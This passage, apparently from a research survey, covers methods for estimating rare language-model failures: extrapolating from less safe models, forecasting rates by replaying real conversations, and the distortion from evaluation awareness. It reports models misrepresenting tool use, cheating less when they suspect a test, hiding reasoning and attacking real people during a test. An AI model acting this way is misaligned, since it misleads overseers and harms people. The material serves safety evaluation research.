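Setting α = 1 gives the original model, and α = 0 gives the less safe one. As α increases from 0 to 1, the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly linearly over much of the range.

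A simple case suggests why. Suppose compliance depends on one choice between two tokens, "Sure" and "Sorry". The original model picks "Sure" with probability 0.001 and the less safe model with probability 0.9. Mixing the logits makes the log odds exactly linear in α, so the probability is about 9% halfway between the models. When the probability is small, it nearly equals the odds, so its logarithm is also almost linear in α. Real answers involve hundreds of choices among thousands of tokens, so the linear relationship is only an observed pattern for them.

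The algorithm starts at α = 0.95 and moves towards the less safe model in steps of 0.05, drawing ten answers at each step until at least half comply. It then moves back towards the original model with a larger sample at each step, up to 100 answers, and stops when a sample contains no compliant answer. A line fitted to the logarithms of the measured rates gives the prediction at α = 1.

Pernice and Aranguri tested this on requests from HarmBench that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. Some of these requests got at least one compliant answer in 100,000 attempts. The method distinguished them from the rest as well as direct sampling did, while using up to 30 times fewer answers. Each answer from a mixed model requires running two models, however, so the reduction in computation is closer to 15-fold.

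They scored the methods by the probability that a request from the first group ranks above one from the second. Multiplying every estimate by 1,000 would not change that score, so the 30-fold reduction applies to sorting requests, not to estimating their failure rates. The labels also came from an automated judge, and if it wrongly flags just one of the 100,000 answers, a safe request ends up in the wrong group. The method also beat importance sampling, but that baseline sampled directly from the less safe model, without the blending and switching that Angell and colleagues use to control the weights.

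If the relation is curved, the prediction is biased. Suppose the rate of open compliance is 10^(−6α), while harmful stories have a constant rate of 9 × 10⁻⁶. Samples of 100 answers can measure only rates above roughly 1%, so the stories are too rare to detect. The measured points lie almost perfectly on a line that predicts a rate of 10⁻⁶ for the original model, but the true rate is 10⁻⁵. If every route to harm follows its own straight line, the total can only curve upwards, so a line fitted where failures are common gives too low an estimate. If safety training makes refusals much firmer close to the original model, the curve bends down and the estimate is too high.

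Sampling more answers makes the extrapolated line more precise but does not correct its bias. Importance sampling is correct on average, so a rare run with a huge estimate may reveal what other runs missed, but extrapolation has no such warning sign.

The stopping rule adds a smaller error. A mixed model with a true rate of 0.5% enters the fit only if at least one of its 100 answers complies, and its measured rate is then at least 1%. This tends to flatten the line and raise the estimate. An error in the slope also affects the prediction more as the distance from the fitted points grows. If those points are centred on α = 0.23 and the rate falls by five orders of magnitude over the whole range, a 10% error in the slope changes the prediction by a factor of 2.4.

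The method needs only a failure rate for each mixed model. It could therefore work for a whole test procedure, such as an automated multi-turn attack, without computing the probability of any single conversation.

### How close the samplers come to real failures

PosteriorBench tests whether a method can produce a model's rare outputs in their natural proportions. Xun and colleagues took 20 short requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and drew 50 million answers to each from Qwen3.5-0.8B, for a total of one billion answers of at most 50 tokens. They searched these answers for seven behaviours that a simple text rule can recognise, including profanity, switching to Chinese and mentioning goblins. They chose 21 combinations of request and behaviour as tasks, with probabilities from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹.

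For each task, a method has to build a sampler that shows the behaviour in at least 10% of its answers and uses at most twice as much compute per answer as the original model. Xun and colleagues use two KL divergences to compare the sampler's successful answers with 250 real examples. One measures how well the sampler covers the real examples, and the other measures how plausible the sampler's answers are for the original model.

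No method was faithful while using few model runs. Prompts and changes to the activations needed few runs, but they improved little beyond about 100,000. Fine-tuning on real examples kept improving and matched them after about a million runs, most of which went to finding the examples. Hardly any of the more elaborate training methods from earlier work beat fine-tuning with the same number of runs. Those methods included the training method for twisted SMC, but only in a version that used yes-or-no labels.

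A sampler can produce a rare behaviour very often and still be useless for estimating its probability. Importance sampling needs roughly e^D/q answers, where D is the coverage divergence and q is the share of the sampler's answers that show the behaviour. On one profanity task, the best automatically chosen prompt had a divergence of about 25, so an accurate estimate would take about 80 billion answers even if every one contained profanity. The behaviour has a probability of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵, which direct sampling would estimate to within 10% from 1.8 million answers.

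Xun and colleagues used 960 answers from each sampler to estimate the probability. The best prompt-based methods were typically wrong by a factor of 20 to 90. Fine-tuning did best and was typically wrong by a factor of about four, but it took roughly four million model runs. With the same number of runs, direct sampling would find about 40 examples of even the rarest behaviour and have an error of 16%. Direct sampling is therefore the better way to estimate a single probability in this range. A trained sampler is more useful to a developer who wants many examples of a failure to study.

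Samplers that needed fewer than 960 answers, according to the formula, had a median error of 7%. Most of the others underestimated the probability, and the error grew with the number of answers they needed.

Changing the activations, as Angell and colleagues do, reached the 10% threshold on 12 of the 21 tasks. In a wider set of 108 tasks, it always succeeded for profanity and Chinese characters and always failed for mentions of goblins or ChatGPT, however common the behaviour was. A good result for refusals is therefore weak evidence that the approach works for other behaviours.

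Short answers and text rules make the benchmark easier than most real evaluations. Xun and colleagues also tested two behaviours that need a judge, encouraging suicide and claiming to have a human body, in answers of up to 2,048 tokens. Every method did worse than on the main benchmark, even though the probabilities were 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻⁴. This is partly because differences between the sampler and the original model add up over a longer answer.

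The table compares these methods with those that use a graded guide. Any of the methods may use a judge as a second learned component, unless an exact rule defines the event. The last column gives the lowest probability at which someone has compared the method with a reference, whether or not the method did well.

| Method | Access needed | Where a learned component enters | How it fails | Lowest probability checked |
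|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Ensemble | Continuing unfinished answers; internal representations for the best guides | Score that guides copying | Apparent bias if the score misses a route to harm | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, toxic stories |
| Twisted SMC with a trained twist | Token probabilities | Twist that guides copying | Apparent bias, especially if training finds few examples | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, toxic stories |
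| Importance sampling from a less safe copy | Model weights | Copy that writes the answers | Apparent bias if the copy rarely writes some harmful answers | About 10⁻⁴ in its developers' tests, 10⁻⁵ in others' |
| Iterative Unalignment | Model weights and training | Copy trained with a graded hint | Apparent bias if the hint or the training neglects some harmful answers | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, single tokens |
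| Logit path extrapolation | Logits of the original and a less safe model | Less safe model and a fitted line | Bias that more samples can't remove if the relation bends | About 10⁻⁵, for sorting requests |
| Fine-tuning on examples from direct sampling | Model weights and training | Copy trained on the examples | Too few examples of the rarest behaviours | 10⁻⁵, text rules |

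## From an estimated probability to a rate in deployment

Because the overall failure rate is an average over prompts, even an exact failure probability for one prompt contributes only that prompt's share.

Suppose one prompt in 100,000 fails 10% of the time and the rest almost never fail. The overall failure rate is 10⁻⁵ × 0.1, or 10⁻⁶. If a developer picks 300 prompts at random, there is a 99.7% chance that the sample contains no bad prompts, and the developer will report a rate near zero even after measuring each prompt's failure probability exactly. If the sample includes one bad prompt, the estimate is 0.1/300, which is over 300 times too high. This is the apparent bias described earlier, but it comes from sampling prompts instead of particles. If the developer hand-picks harmful requests, converting their average failure probability into a deployment rate also requires knowing how often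 users send such requests.

Better estimates for each prompt help only up to a point. Let μ be the average failure probability over prompts and M the average of its square. The relative variance of an estimate from n random prompts is about 1/(nμ) with one answer to each prompt, and about M/(nμ²) with exact probabilities. Knowing the exact probabilities therefore multiplies the number of prompts needed by M/μ, which is 0.1 in the example. For a 10% error, the developer would need 10 million prompts instead of 100 million. A splitting run on each of those 10 million would take far more compute than one answer to each of the 100 million. Splitting within prompts is worthwhile when many prompts share a similar tiny probability, because a few accurate estimates can then represent the rest.

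The algorithm can also treat the prompt as part of the sample, copying and varying prompts along with answers. It then needs a population of prompts to draw from, and it estimates a rate for that population.

### Prompts that no user sent

The staged methods tested so far use very different populations. Parulekar and Liu's GA-AMLS estimates probabilities over strings of random tokens from a benchmark built to compare estimators.

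RARETRAP decodes its prompts from Gaussian draws. Eshra and colleagues call the results controlled reference measures, not estimates of how common a behaviour is in deployment. They argue that a fixed population allows fair comparisons between models, and that a well-aligned model should rarely misbehave under any such population. But a comparison holds only for the population chosen. GPT-OSS-20B gave very long replies more often than Mistral-7B-Instruct when each model's own embeddings shaped its prompts, but less often when Qwen3-0.6B's embeddings shaped the prompts for both.

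Wang and colleagues claim that SCARCE can estimate the probability of a jailbreak per turn of conversation across a realistic population of users, given the share who are hostile. Lowering that assumed share from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 lowers the estimate by a factor of 100, a much larger effect than the 2.6% average error of their best score function.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has a more direct source of prompts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replay old conversations with a new model:

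1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have an automated grader label the reply for each kind of misbehaviour. The share flagged is the forecast.
4. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare.

This is direct sampling, so no guiding score can mislead it. The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and several releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the researchers revised the simulation after the release but fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes. They later corrected errors in the baselines. Some of the final figures, per 100,000 replies, were:

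| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the logarithms of the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 over 60 pairs of release and category, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. Assuming that rates would not change from the previous model would probably also give a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories and was no better overall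 on the measure chosen in advance.

The simulation did better where rates changed, beating the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours the simulation, though, because it includes only the cases where assuming no change is most wrong, and a developer can't identify those before release. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts is a fairer comparison. Across three releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 changes of at least 1.5-fold in disallowed content, compared with seven for the difficult prompts.

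The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The forecast rate was 21 times too low. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, so that any difference from its real rate had to come from the simulated environment. That difference was the main source of the largest errors. Without it, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Calculator hacking is common enough to measure easily by direct sampling, so splitting would only have given a more precise estimate of the inaccurate simulated rate.

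The comparison does not test the grader. If the grader fails to detect some kind of harm, that harm is missing from both the forecast and the observed rate, and the two can still agree perfectly. The data also leave out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' software. Hostile users may well prefer some of these.

Outside auditors lack the private logs, but they can replay WildChat's public conversations. Forecasts from these were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI data. Agents are harder to replay, because a coding agent may call hundreds of tools whose outputs depend on files and networks that have since changed. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools. They then asked a judge model to pick the real run from a pair. The judge chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time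 when the simulator had the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool outputs and read-only network access, but only 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these.

### Where the resolution runs out

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's 2025 volume, a failure at that rate would happen 12,500 times a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations.

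Finding a new kind of failure takes more than one example. For GPT-5.4, the researchers assumed their audit would detect any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times among about 700,000 replies. Allowing for chance and for up to ten new kinds, they could rule out only new kinds of misbehaviour more common than about three in 100,000 replies.

Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations in which misbehaviour is more likely, then correcting for the oversampling. Splitting could also do this if every particle started from a logged conversation. A misleading score would again produce apparent bias, and weighting cannot account for requests that are missing from the logs because users will make them only once the new model has new abilities.

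### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a much larger one. They start from each prompt's own failure probability p and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If Q(n) is the score that one prompt in n exceeds, then for large n

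log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the small set and extend the line. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. Here −log₁₀ p falls from 6 to 4, so the factor is two-thirds. The forecast is then that one prompt in 10,000 has a failure probability above 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 has one above 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%.

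In the main tests, a model wrote 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest failure probability in sets of 10,000 to 90,000, so the longest extrapolation was to a set 900 times as large as the sample. To avoid sampling many answers, they mostly computed the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or of a keyword in it.

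Of these forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the truth. The tail fit's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of 50), compared with 2.4 for a method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. Even if every forecast in the better 72% was off by a full factor of ten, the rest must have been off by an average of 3.5 orders of magnitude. The tail fit gave too low a probability 34% of the time, and the normal fit 72% of the time, so the tail fit tends to overestimate the probability, which is the safer error.

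Other quantities were easier to forecast. Forecasts of the share of prompts whose keyword probability exceeds a set threshold were off by an average factor of six or seven. Forecasts of the chance that at least one of up to 500,000 answers contains the fixed sentence were off by a factor of about 20 when they used 1,000 prompts. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. Its forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of only about 1.5, but the failure probabilities in that experiment were large enough to measure with 100 to 500 answers per prompt.

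Splitting could supply the small probabilities that this method needs, but its errors would affect the forecast. If apparent bias made both starting values in the example ten times too low, the forecast for one prompt in 100,000 would fall from 1.7% to about 0.3%.

The fit can also miss a separate type of prompt. In the example at the start of this section, a set of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of containing none of the bad ones. If it contains none, the ten highest scores come from ordinary prompts, and a line fitted to them may not predict the jump to 10%. Jones and colleagues assume that the small set and the later prompts come from the same population, and did not test what happens when users change their behaviour.

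### When the model suspects a test

A test can use perfectly realistic prompts and still give the wrong rate if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. In one alignment test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

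Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 tasks when it suspects nothing and once in 100,000 when it suspects a test. If it suspects one in 96% of test runs, the measured rate is

0.96 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.04 × 10⁻⁴ = 1.36 × 10⁻⁵

If the model rarely suspects in real use that it is being tested, the true rate is about 10⁻⁴, roughly seven times the test's rate of 1.36 × 10⁻⁵. Drawing more samples from the same test and using splitting both converge to the lower number, because both estimate the probability of failure under the test's conditions.

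AISI's 96% measures how often the thought of being tested came up, not how often it changed what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a figure that comes closer to measuring the effect on behaviour. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a reading of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no indication of how large the effect was, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

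A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. The result, which peralice calls tentative, comes from one task, chosen because an earlier experiment had suggested it would be revealing.

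Tests can also overstate the failure rate in deployment. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the test or a wrong one shifted the success rate substantially, in opposite directions. A developer therefore can't treat a measured failure rate as a lower bound and multiply it by a safety margin.

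Realistic contexts reduce the problem. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations. Like those evaluations, RARETRAP's unreadable strings would presumably be easy to tell from ordinary requests.

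Keeping only the runs in which the model doesn't mention a test can still include runs in which it suspects one. A model can do so without writing it down, and AISI found that recent models can do more reasoning without visible steps. The discarded runs may also contain real failures. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that in simulated repeats the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model appears to believe that nobody real is involved.
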